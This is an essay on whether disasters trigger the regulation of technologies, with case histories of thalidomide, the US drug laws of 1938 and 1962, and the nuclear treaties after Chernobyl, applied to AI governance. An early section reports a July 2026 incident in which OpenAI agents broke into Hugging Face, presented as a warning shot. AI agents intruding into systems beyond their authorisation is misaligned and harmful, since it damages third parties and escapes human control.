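# Disasters and political shocks as triggers for governing a technology, and what they imply for AI

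## The claim that a disaster can make a technology governable

Governments adopted many of the main safety rules for modern technologies in the months or years after something went wrong. The United States Congress tightened its drug law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. Governments agreed on two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant in April 1986. Congress made airport screening a federal responsibility about ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

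Because of cases like these, some people expect that governments will not regulate a powerful technology effectively until a disaster has shown everyone the danger, and that they will do so afterwards. They now mostly have artificial intelligence in mind, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

That expectation combines the claim that nothing serious will happen without a disaster with the claim that a disaster is enough, or nearly enough, to get good rules. People who say "it will take a Chernobyl" often mean the first and let the listener assume the second.

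### Who makes the claim

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made this claim in a Guardian interview published on November 3, 2026, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*. He expected an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next, and thought it "may be enough to make people really pay attention", according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. He meant a disaster the world could recover from, such as a cyberattack on the electricity supply or an outage that stops the financial system for a week.

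Hinton also thinks a smaller accident has already happened. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that take actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hinton compared the break-in to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, later in November, he repeated the comparison and said that after an AI Chernobyl "maybe people will come to their senses". Both statements are hedged and are about people paying attention, and Hinton did not promise that good rules would follow.

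Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, relayed a much harsher version on a podcast in mid-2026. He said the chief executive of an AI company, whom he did not name, had told him that governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered a disaster that led governments to act the best case. In the other case, governments would stay out, and a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would come later. *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, by Nathan Gardels, quotes the exchange.

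Russell's interviewer, Nils Gilman, concludes from this in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the industry's leaders have accepted that a disaster is needed. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a secondhand account of one anonymous executive. A little more evidence comes from *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, in which the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relays an October 2026 Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for a first AI disaster that would bring strict limits on the technology. But a company can prepare for a disaster without believing that regulation depends on one.

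It is also unclear how big a "Chernobyl" has to be. Hinton's example is a temporary blackout. Russell, in Gilman's account, described either a power grid or financial system down for weeks, with people dying because hospitals and medicine deliveries had stopped, or an engineered pathogen. He estimated that Chernobyl killed around four thousand people and cost a trillion dollars in today's money, and that Covid killed twenty million and cost sixteen trillion. Events at opposite ends of that range would put very different pressure on a government and leave it with very different capacity to respond.

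The most careful version of this claim comes from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global rules may only become possible once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. In their account, the United States and China each put national advantage ahead of cooperation, smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want limits on it, and governments lack the staff and computing power to check what companies tell them. By their estimate, the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute over two years is less than the major private labs spend in a week. A crisis could temporarily weaken these obstacles. They add that past crises have often produced "governance of some kind" but have not reliably produced good governance,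 and that the quality depends heavily on what people prepared beforehand.

The unnamed executive holds that a disaster is necessary, Hinton thinks it might help, and Wilkinson and colleagues hold that it may well be necessary but is certainly not sufficient. Evidence against one of these positions does not necessarily refute the others.

### Why policy might wait for a shock

Political scientists have studied this for decades, mostly without AI in mind. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how policy on most subjects hardly changes for years, then changes a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

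Their explanation is that legislatures can attend to only a few things at once and leave everything else to small circles of specialists, officials and companies, who share a favourable picture of the subject and keep outsiders away from it. If that picture becomes unfavourable, new people get interested and take the subject to courts, committees or local governments where the old circle has less influence. Each defeat for the old circle attracts more challengers, which makes further defeats more likely. In later work on the US federal budget, Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues found the same pattern. Compared with a bell curve, yearly changes in spending included far more tiny changes, more enormous ones and fewer of middling size.

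This supports the idea that rules on AI, if they come, may come suddenly, but it does not show that sudden change needs a disaster. An election or a slow shift in how people see a subject can also start such a change.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes in more detail how the moment arrives. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy, and concluded that three separate processes, which he called streams, have to meet. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and redraft proposals, often for years, and the ones that survive are workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests.

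A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They keep a proposal ready, sometimes for a decade, and push it when a window opens. A window can close because the news moves on or a sympathetic minister leaves office. It can also close because legislators have passed something and think they have dealt with the problem, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to pass a weak rule first and strengthen it later.

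Disasters mostly add to the problem stream. Thomas Birkland used the term focusing event for a sudden, visible and fairly rare event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. The event must cause harm or point to worse harm in future, and the harm must fall mainly on one place or group. The timing matters because officials and companies usually learn of a problem first and get to describe it first. They lose that head start when everybody learns of it at once. A focusing event does not necessarily lead to new law, and Birkland's own results differ from one kind of hazard to another.

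Three Mile Island, the comparison Hinton chose, shows how the streams work. On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time. But about 140,000 people left the area, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a very similar accident, had opened twelve days earlier. Within a week, nuclear safety had become a prominent public concern, as the problem stream requires.

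Part of the solution was known before the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked for clearer instructions to operators, but nobody sent them out. The commission that President Carter appointed after the accident uncovered this history and recommended changes to operator training, emergency planning and the regulator itself. The politics had also changed, with public support for nuclear power now divided and the power companies aware that one badly run plant endangered all of them. By December 1979 the companies had set up their own body to inspect plants and compare their performance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was rewriting its requirements.

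The same accident produced no international treaty. No fallout had crossed a border, so other governments treated it as an American failure with some useful lessons. They had no draft agreement waiting and little reason to negotiate one. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them. A disaster can create an opportunity for national regulation without creating one for international rules, and this matters for AI because much of the hope for governing it rests on international rules.

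Of the three streams, Hinton already has a proposal, and his "Chernobyl" would supply the problem. He wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and NDTV Profit reports that he cited thalidomide to argue that companies should have to show more benefit than harm before they release a model. The politics are less certain. When the Guardian asked him who would sit up and take notice, he answered "World leaders other than Trump". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies, and its president opposes international controls on the technology, so by Hinton's own account the disaster may not move the government whose cooperation matters most.

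### Harm, discovery and demonstration

People in AI debates tend to use "Chernobyl" for any event that might make governments take the risks seriously. The broader term "shock" here means any sudden event or discovery that changes how urgent a risk looks, whether or not it hurt anyone. There are at least three kinds.

Most of the famous shocks involved actual harm, including thalidomide, Chernobyl, September 11 and Covid. Once there are victims, it is hard to dismiss the danger as imaginary, and people argue instead about what caused the harm and who should pay.

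A second kind is the discovery of harm still to come. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. Nobody could point to a person it had killed. The evidence was a set of measurements, which could prompt action only if governments believed the scientists who made them.

The third is a demonstration of capability, in which a technology does something people had thought was years away. Gilman's account of his conversation with Russell includes a recent example. Russell said that Anthropic's model Fable 5 showed such alarming skill at cyberattacks in testing that the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it three days after its release. He also said that the White House had begun talks with the major AI companies about an approval system like the one for drugs, and he thought such talks would have been unthinkable six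 months earlier.

If Russell is right about this, the unnamed executive is, strictly speaking, wrong, since a government stepped in without a disaster. But a couple of weeks later Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions, so the executive could fairly reply that he meant *effective* intervention.

Demonstrations of capability also make the technology more attractive, which the other two kinds mostly don't. The ozone hole, for example, gave no one a reason to want more ozone depletion. But a minister who learns that an AI model can break into well-defended computers may want to restrict it or to own it before a rival does, and could easily want both.

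The term "warning shot", common in AI debates, means an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. Whether an event counts as one depends on what people conclude from it, so any of the three kinds can qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face damaged the company and also showed what a group of agents could do together. Hinton treats it as a warning shot, but it only works as one if enough other people draw the same conclusion.

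### What a case has to show

Anyone who cites Chernobyl or thalidomide in support of the claim should be able to say what people knew and had already drafted before the disaster, what changed afterwards and how fast, what would probably have happened without the disaster, and whether the resulting rules fit the risk.

Fit is how far a rule, as written and enforced, reduces both the hazard behind the disaster and the wider risk that the disaster revealed. A rule can reduce one and do little about the other. Better training for American reactor operators was a sensible response to a stuck valve and confusion in the control room, but it did not address reactor designs in the Soviet Union or a country's duty to warn its neighbours.

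Speed is the easiest of these to measure, but it is misleading. When a treaty follows a disaster by five months, the disaster may have caused it, or somebody may have already spent years on the text, in which case the disaster brought forward an agreement that might have come anyway. Telling which is true requires looking at what was in draft, who was blocking it and why they stopped, and what happened in places that the shock did not reach. For example, American utilities had all but stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. Baumgartner and Jones traced the turn against the industry back to the years around 1970.

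Whether a shock caused the rules and whether the rules fit the risk are separate questions. A legislature can pass a law purely because of a disaster and aim it at the wrong target, since the weeks after a disaster are a bad time to work out what caused it. It can also pass an excellent law that would have passed anyway. Researchers can judge whether the shock mattered from drafts, votes and the positions people held before and after it. To judge fit, they have to understand the hazard and check whether anyone enforced the rule. The hopeful version of the claim about AI is true only if the disaster brings rules that would not otherwise have arrived in time, and those rules work.

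The usual list of cases is also skewed toward disasters that led to rules. People remember thalidomide and Chernobyl partly because laws and treaties followed. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that not every crisis changes how governments act, but disasters that changed nothing seldom turn up in arguments about AI. The familiar cases are therefore evidence of how a shock leads to rules and what those rules were worth, but not of how often this happens.

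## Thalidomide and the drug laws of the 1960s

Hinton cites thalidomide when he asks for an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As the usual account says, the sedative maimed thousands of babies and Congress responded with a strong law. But thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer held it up using powers the agency had had since 1938, and the law began as an effort to lower drug prices.

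### Sold without a prescription

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. It looked so harmless that customers could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness because it also relieved nausea (Warsh, 2018). Within a few years it was on sale in dozens of countries.

The first known victim of thalidomide was born before the drug went on sale. In 1956 a Grünenthal employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, who gave birth on Christmas Day to a girl without ears, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Hardly anyone could have drawn a conclusion from one child. The drug does its damage only if the mother takes it during a few weeks of early pregnancy, the harm shows up in the child months later, and many women who took it had healthy babies. Doctors noticed the harm because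 the injury was so rare. Those who might have expected to see one child in a career with hands growing almost directly from the shoulders began seeing several in a year.

In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide of causing birth defects. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had come to suspect it too. The company took the drug off the West German market at the end of the month, after a Sunday newspaper printed the allegation. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of birth defects worldwide at more than ten thousand. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

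### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

The drug company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA on September 12, 1960, to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application looked routine, so the agency gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist. Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. It could then start selling the drug after 60 days without explicit approval, unless the FDA stopped it or extended the review, to a maximum of 180 days. Kelsey repeatedly ruled the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time.

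Kelsey had good reasons for not approving thalidomide. Merrell had sent testimonials where she expected clinical data. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, called one part of the file "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet, and she began to wonder what a drug that did this might do to a fetus. In a memo of September 26, 1961, which KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces, she wrote that she had told Merrell of this worry. The company was then pressing her for a decision so that it could have the drug in shops by Christmas. Lenz raised the alarm two months later, and Merrell withdrew its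 application the following March.

The FDA never rejected thalidomide, though people often say it did. The Cato Institute (2024) includes this claim in a list of myths about the case, and argues that there is no reason to doubt the agency would eventually have approved the drug. That seems too confident, since Kelsey was already asking about pregnancy and Merrell had no good answer. But keeping the drug off the market did depend on one stubborn reviewer who knew how to restart the review deadline.

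The protection also had a large gap. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, explains that before 1962 a company could give an unapproved drug to qualified investigators as long as the label said it was for research. Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors this way and told them they did not have to report any results. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, and some of the 17 American cases came from this supposed trial.

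### A bill about the price of pills

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 for reasons unrelated to birth defects. Wilkening (2019) recounts in *The price of pills* that Americans were spending more and more on prescriptions, and that the Federal Trade Commission had published a report on the pricing and patents of antibiotics in 1958.

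Kefauver's hearings produced the accusation that drug companies made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results, advertised them heavily to busy doctors and charged high prices for drugs no better than those the doctors already prescribed. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, quotes a former medical director of a drug company, who told the senators that firms "market so many of their failures". On this view, requiring proof that a drug worked was mainly a way to stop people wasting money.

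Kefauver's bill, introduced in April 1961, would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years, restricted patents on slightly altered drugs, and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. In June 1962 officials from the Kennedy administration and the industry gave the subcommittee an alternative bill with no patent provisions. Kefauver denounced this in public, the administration backed away, and the bill looked dead.

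On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about the FDA doctor who had kept thalidomide out of the country. By most accounts, someone on Kefauver's staff had pointed Mintz to the story. Kefauver was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense. He had a proposal but no way to pass it, and his staff seem to have helped create the political opportunity he needed.

Thalidomide injuries had been accumulating for years before Grünenthal withdrew the drug. Most Americans learned of them suddenly, from a newspaper story nearly eight months after the withdrawal. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) puts thalidomide among the "slowly materializing epidemics", in contrast to an instantaneous disaster such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India.

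Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. Both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments with no votes against, and Kennedy signed them on October 10, 87 days after Mintz's article.

The law kept Kefauver's name and the efficacy requirement, but it dropped compulsory licensing, the limits on patents, and most of the other measures he had hoped would lower prices. A minor one remained, requiring labels and advertisements to show a drug's generic name, which made it easier for doctors to prescribe a cheaper version. Congress instead added controls on the testing of new drugs, which thalidomide had made urgent.

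Peltzman doubted that the law would have passed without thalidomide, and the state of the bill in June 1962 supports him. But some of the protection did not require Congress. The FDA proposed its own stricter rules for experimental drugs on August 10, two months before Kennedy signed the law. The shock seems to have revived a failing bill, pushed through the provisions on testing and efficacy, and done nothing for the provisions about money that Kefauver cared about most.

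### What the law required

A company now had to prove that its drug worked as claimed, and testimonials like those Merrell had sent to Kelsey were no longer enough. The statute required "substantial evidence", defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In practice, this came to mean trials comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

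A company also needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug. The agency still had a deadline for its review, but the company could no longer sell the drug just because the deadline had passed.

Before testing a drug on people, a company had to give the FDA its plan and the results of its laboratory and animal work, and the agency could stop a trial at any point. Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, but a broad exception let doctors skip consent where it was "not feasible" or, in their professional judgement, against the patient's interests. After approval, companies had to report adverse reactions to the FDA. The law also set standards for factories and required companies to summarise side effects in advertisements to doctors.

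On the law's fiftieth anniversary, the FDA quoted Margaret Hamburg, a later commissioner, as saying that with these amendments the agency was "no longer a helpless bystander". This somewhat understates what the agency could do before, since Kelsey had stopped thalidomide without them.

### How well the law fitted the drug

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and a controlled trial would have confirmed this. The danger was to the fetus, but the most prominent requirement of the 1962 law was proof of efficacy, which does not directly address that danger.

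Two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, go further and argue that the new law would not have stopped thalidomide, partly because of the strain of rodent that a company would have used in its tests. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique of animal testing, argues that pregnant rats and mice can take thalidomide without bearing deformed young, so a company that tested it on them would have found nothing wrong. The paper calls the 1962 law an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic".

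Calling the 1962 law a product of panic overstates the case. Thalidomide does cause birth defects in rabbits, and in 1966 the FDA issued guidelines that asked companies to test drugs on pregnant animals of more than one species. Those guidelines were the measure most likely to catch another thalidomide, though FDA staff wrote them four years after the statute, which did not spell out such tests. The law's controls on drug testing would also have made it much harder for Merrell to distribute an unapproved drug to 20,000 people. Ending automatic approval mattered a good deal too, because a more easygoing reviewer than Kelsey could have let thalidomide through by missing a deadline.

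The efficacy rule also has a decent safety argument behind it. Almost every drug harms someone, so a regulator can judge whether the harm is acceptable only if it knows how much the drug helps. But Kefauver had argued for proof of efficacy mostly on grounds of cost, and the connection with thalidomide is loose. The law suited the wider problem of badly tested drugs fairly well, but suited the hazard to the fetus rather poorly.

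### The poisoning behind the 1938 Act

The rule that protected Americans from thalidomide came out of an earlier disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the liquid as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it. The company's only offence under the existing law was calling the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

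Here too, the bill predated the deaths. Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 drug law since 1933. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that by 1937 they had settled most of their disagreements with opponents, but Congress had stalled. The deaths got the bill moving, and Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with reshaping the bill's drug provisions. The final law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

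Carpenter and Sin use the 1938 Act to examine what they describe as a commonplace among scholars of regulation, that new laws follow tragedies. In its simple form, the idea is that a dramatic event stirs up the public and politicians respond. This leaves out the five years of drafting and the change to the bill. The change may be the more important effect, since a law passed in 1936 would probably have been weaker on the point that mattered in 1960.

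Elixir Sulfanilamide is a much better example than thalidomide of a disaster that led to a law addressing its cause. The elixir was poisonous and killed people after being sold without toxicity tests, and the new law required such tests. The law's most famous case, thalidomide, came 22 years later.

### What happened to new drugs

Sam Peltzman, then an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the costs of the 1962 law. He started with a count of new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient never sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

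To test whether the law had caused the drop, Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without it. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. With figures from after 1962, the same equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than were actually introduced, and he attributed the entire gap to the law. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain. The Americans had introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

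Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs were the useless ones Kefauver had complained about. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for those drugs would have fallen once doctors found out, but it hardly fell. For one year's worth of new drugs from before the law, he estimated that buyers gained $43 million in the first year beyond what they paid, and wasted $0.4 million on drugs that disappointed them. He concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. He told readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

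Economists soon took up the paper, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal. Peltzman's estimate has some weak points. His equation rests on 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. He could explain that fall by changes in the market, but a reader less sure of the equation might see a decline that was already under way. British drug research also became less productive in the 1960s, though less sharply, so the American law is unlikely to be the whole cause.

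A deeper problem is that Peltzman used sales to measure whether drugs worked. Many illnesses get better by themselves, so doctors and patients can credit a useless pill for the recovery. Controlled trials exist because experience misleads people in this way. Peltzman also checked his result against expert opinion. The American Medical Association's reviewers had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62, either because the drugs might not work or because they seemed no better value than an existing one. The reviewers had such doubts about 9 of 94 drugs from 1964–70. Peltzman considered the difference too uncertain to rely on, and thought the money involved was small compared with the benefits of the missing drugs.

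He also left unusually harmful drugs out of the main calculation, which is strange for an analysis of a law that people associate with thalidomide. He covered them in a separate study and said that including them, along with unusually beneficial drugs, made the law look worse.

The finding has held up better than its details. Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* notes that new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973 while the FDA approved none, a gap the agency's critics called the "drug lag". Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, traces Peltzman's influence through several presidents' economic reports and cites later research on the 1992 reforms, which sped up approvals with little loss of safety. That research suggests that at least some of the delay did not make patients safer, though it doesn't show that Congress should have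 left out the requirement to prove efficacy.

### The older drugs, and the women left out of trials

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out which of them worked, and the academy assembled panels of outside specialists for the review, called the Drug Efficacy Study. *Fifty Years of Expert Advice* (Schwartz, 2016) traces the FDA's present use of expert panels to this study.

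The results were bad for the industry and slow to take effect. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Nearly a third had failed, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that useless drugs were a trivial problem. Part of the explanation is that he studied mainly new chemical entities, while many of the failures were combinations of older ingredients, which his method was much less able to assess.

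A lack of money was one reason for the delay. Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, argues that Congress gave the FDA new duties in 1962 without enough funds to carry them out, and that the agency came to rely on the companies it regulated. Peltzman's figures partly support this. Adjusted for inflation, the FDA's budget grew 18 percent a year in the first two years after the law, then 4.4 percent a year until 1970, a slower rate than before thalidomide.

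In 1977, after a second scandal over a drug for pregnant women, the FDA finally addressed the danger to the fetus specifically. It advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of the earliest trials, except those for life-threatening diseases. The advice was clumsy, applying even to women who used contraception or had no male partner. It protected fetuses during those trials, but women still took the drugs once they reached the market, at doses that researchers had worked out largely on men. The FDA reversed the advice in 1993 and asked companies to analyse their results by sex.

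In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. These rules addressed the original hazard, birth defects caused by taking the drug during pregnancy, more directly than any provision of the 1962 law.

### Britain, the European Community and West Germany

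The countries that thalidomide harmed most were generally slower to respond, with the United States acting early despite having few victims and West Germany acting late despite having the most.

Thalidomide had been on sale in Britain since 1958, and no law there required companies to show that a new drug was safe. The government began with a voluntary arrangement in which, from January 1964, a Committee on Safety of Drugs reviewed new products and manufacturers agreed not to sell anything it had not cleared. The committee had no legal power to stop them, but it worked fairly quickly, and in the same year it set up the "yellow card" system through which doctors still report side effects. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and compulsory licensing of drugs started in 1971, almost ten years after thalidomide's withdrawal.

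In January 1965 the European Community adopted a directive that required its six members to make new drugs subject to approval for quality, safety and efficacy. The rules were strong on paper and came fairly quickly, but each government still had to put them into national law. The directive was also meant to help create a common market, which differences between national rules on medicines hindered. Governments had much longer to review products already on sale, and a later directive gave them until 1990 to finish.

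West Germany passed a new medicines law in May 1961, six months before Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. It required companies to register their drugs, but not to prove them safe or effective. Parliament tightened the law in 1964 and asked for evidence of testing. A full system of approval, comparable to the American one, came only with a 1976 law that took effect in 1978. In the meantime, the criminal trial of Grünenthal's managers had begun and ended without a verdict.

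Herder (2023) warns in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that attention to one notorious drug can hide the history of the institutions around it, and the responses to thalidomide support his point. The United States had a senator with a finished bill and a regulator that had been reviewing new drugs for more than twenty years. Britain had neither, and negotiated an interim arrangement with the industry while it wrote a law. West Germany had the most victims of the three, but it had just passed a drug statute, which probably made it easier for legislators to treat the subject as already dealt with.

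## Chernobyl and the nuclear safety conventions

The reforms after Three Mile Island were almost entirely confined to the United States. President Carter's commission, under the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the basic problems lay with people more than with equipment. It faulted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for focusing on large, unlikely pipe breaks and neglecting the small failures that wrecked the reactor.

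That December, the power companies set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends engineers, many on loan from other companies, to spend a week or two at a plant and grade it, then gives the grade to the company's chief executive. INPO has no legal power, but every American nuclear operator belongs to it, and the industry's insurer considers its grades when setting premiums. INPO keeps its reports from the public, which probably makes operators franker but also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the arrangement works.

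Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in the foreword to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that the Soviet Union had not taken up these lessons. He said Soviet plants had neglected operator training and the study of past mishaps, among other things.

### From the explosion to the treaties

On April 26, 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died within months. The graphite in the core burned for days, and the heat lifted radioactive dust high enough to cross Europe.

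The Soviet government did not at first tell other countries about the Chernobyl accident. On the morning of April 28, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff looked for a leak at the plant and found none. Other Swedish stations were detecting the same contamination, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east, so Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening the Soviet news agency issued a few sentences admitting an accident.

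Within three weeks of the accident, both sides in the Cold War had called for international reporting of nuclear accidents. On May 5 G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention obliging countries to report them. Blix went to Moscow, where on May 9 the Soviet government told him it would share what it knew, as he recounts in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Five days later Mikhail Gorbachev went on Soviet television and proposed an international system of prompt warnings.

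The IAEA's board ordered two draft treaties on May 21, one on early notification of accidents and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from July 21 to August 15 and agreed on both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on September 26, five months after the explosion. Fifty countries signed immediately, including the United States and the Soviet Union, the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification treaty came into force a month later, and the assistance treaty in February 1987.

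### Why five months were enough

Most of the work behind the conventions on emergency assistance and accident reporting was done before Chernobyl. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces the IAEA's plans for emergency help back to 1959. The Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963, and it circulated model agreements in 1967. It issued guidelines on mutual assistance in January 1984 and guidelines on reporting accidents a year later. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, had worked on the reporting guidelines.

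The notification treaty borrows heavily from the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The guidelines advised countries to report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and the treaty uses the same phrase to define the accidents that countries must report. The treaty's list of what to tell neighbouring countries is also nearly the same as the guidelines' list, which includes the time and nature of the accident, the character of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public.

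But Chernobyl did change the draft. The guidelines were for neighbouring countries, and in practice they applied if the emergency planning zone around a plant crossed the border. Such zones extend for kilometres or tens of kilometres, so the guidelines did not call for notifying Sweden. The treaty covers any country that an accident may physically affect, and it is binding. When a reporter asked Blix what difference the treaty would have made in April, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

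The IAEA also gave the negotiators somewhere to meet. The Soviet Union had been a member since the agency was founded in 1957, and the agency's staff had both nuclear and legal expertise. The IAEA's published record of the negotiations includes working drafts of both agreements. The experts elected a Dutch chairman and vice-chairmen from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who would convene the talks, and neither side in the Cold War was likely to attend a conference called by the other.

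Governments with nuclear plants wanted to act quickly partly because they wanted to keep building them. One delegate told the September session that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake, according to the IAEA's record of the debate. Blix assured reporters that there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power". A promise to warn neighbouring countries of an accident would reassure the public and require little of these governments.

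The negotiators finished quickly partly because they left out what they could not agree on. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". The Netherlands wanted countries to report voluntarily any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, even if no radiation was likely to cross a border. Others wanted to include accidents with nuclear weapons. The conference sent these proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion, though the five declared nuclear powers promised separately to disclose a weapons accident that threatened a neighbour. Western European governments put their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the Soviet Union refused to pay and the new treaties gave those governments no claim.

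Chernobyl turned advice on early warning into an obligation that the Soviet Union accepted within months, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had relied on voluntary arrangements for nearly three decades. The idea of an early-warning system and most of the treaty's wording probably predated the disaster. For a treaty whose text was largely ready, the change from voluntary to binding seems to me about as clear an effect as a shock can have.

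### What the treaties require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country that has a nuclear accident to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may affect. It must then supply details and keep them up to date. The duty applies only if radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for this, so in practice the country with the accident is the first to judge whether the release qualifies. It can also ask the others to keep its information confidential. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to notify. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country can opt out of both when it joins.

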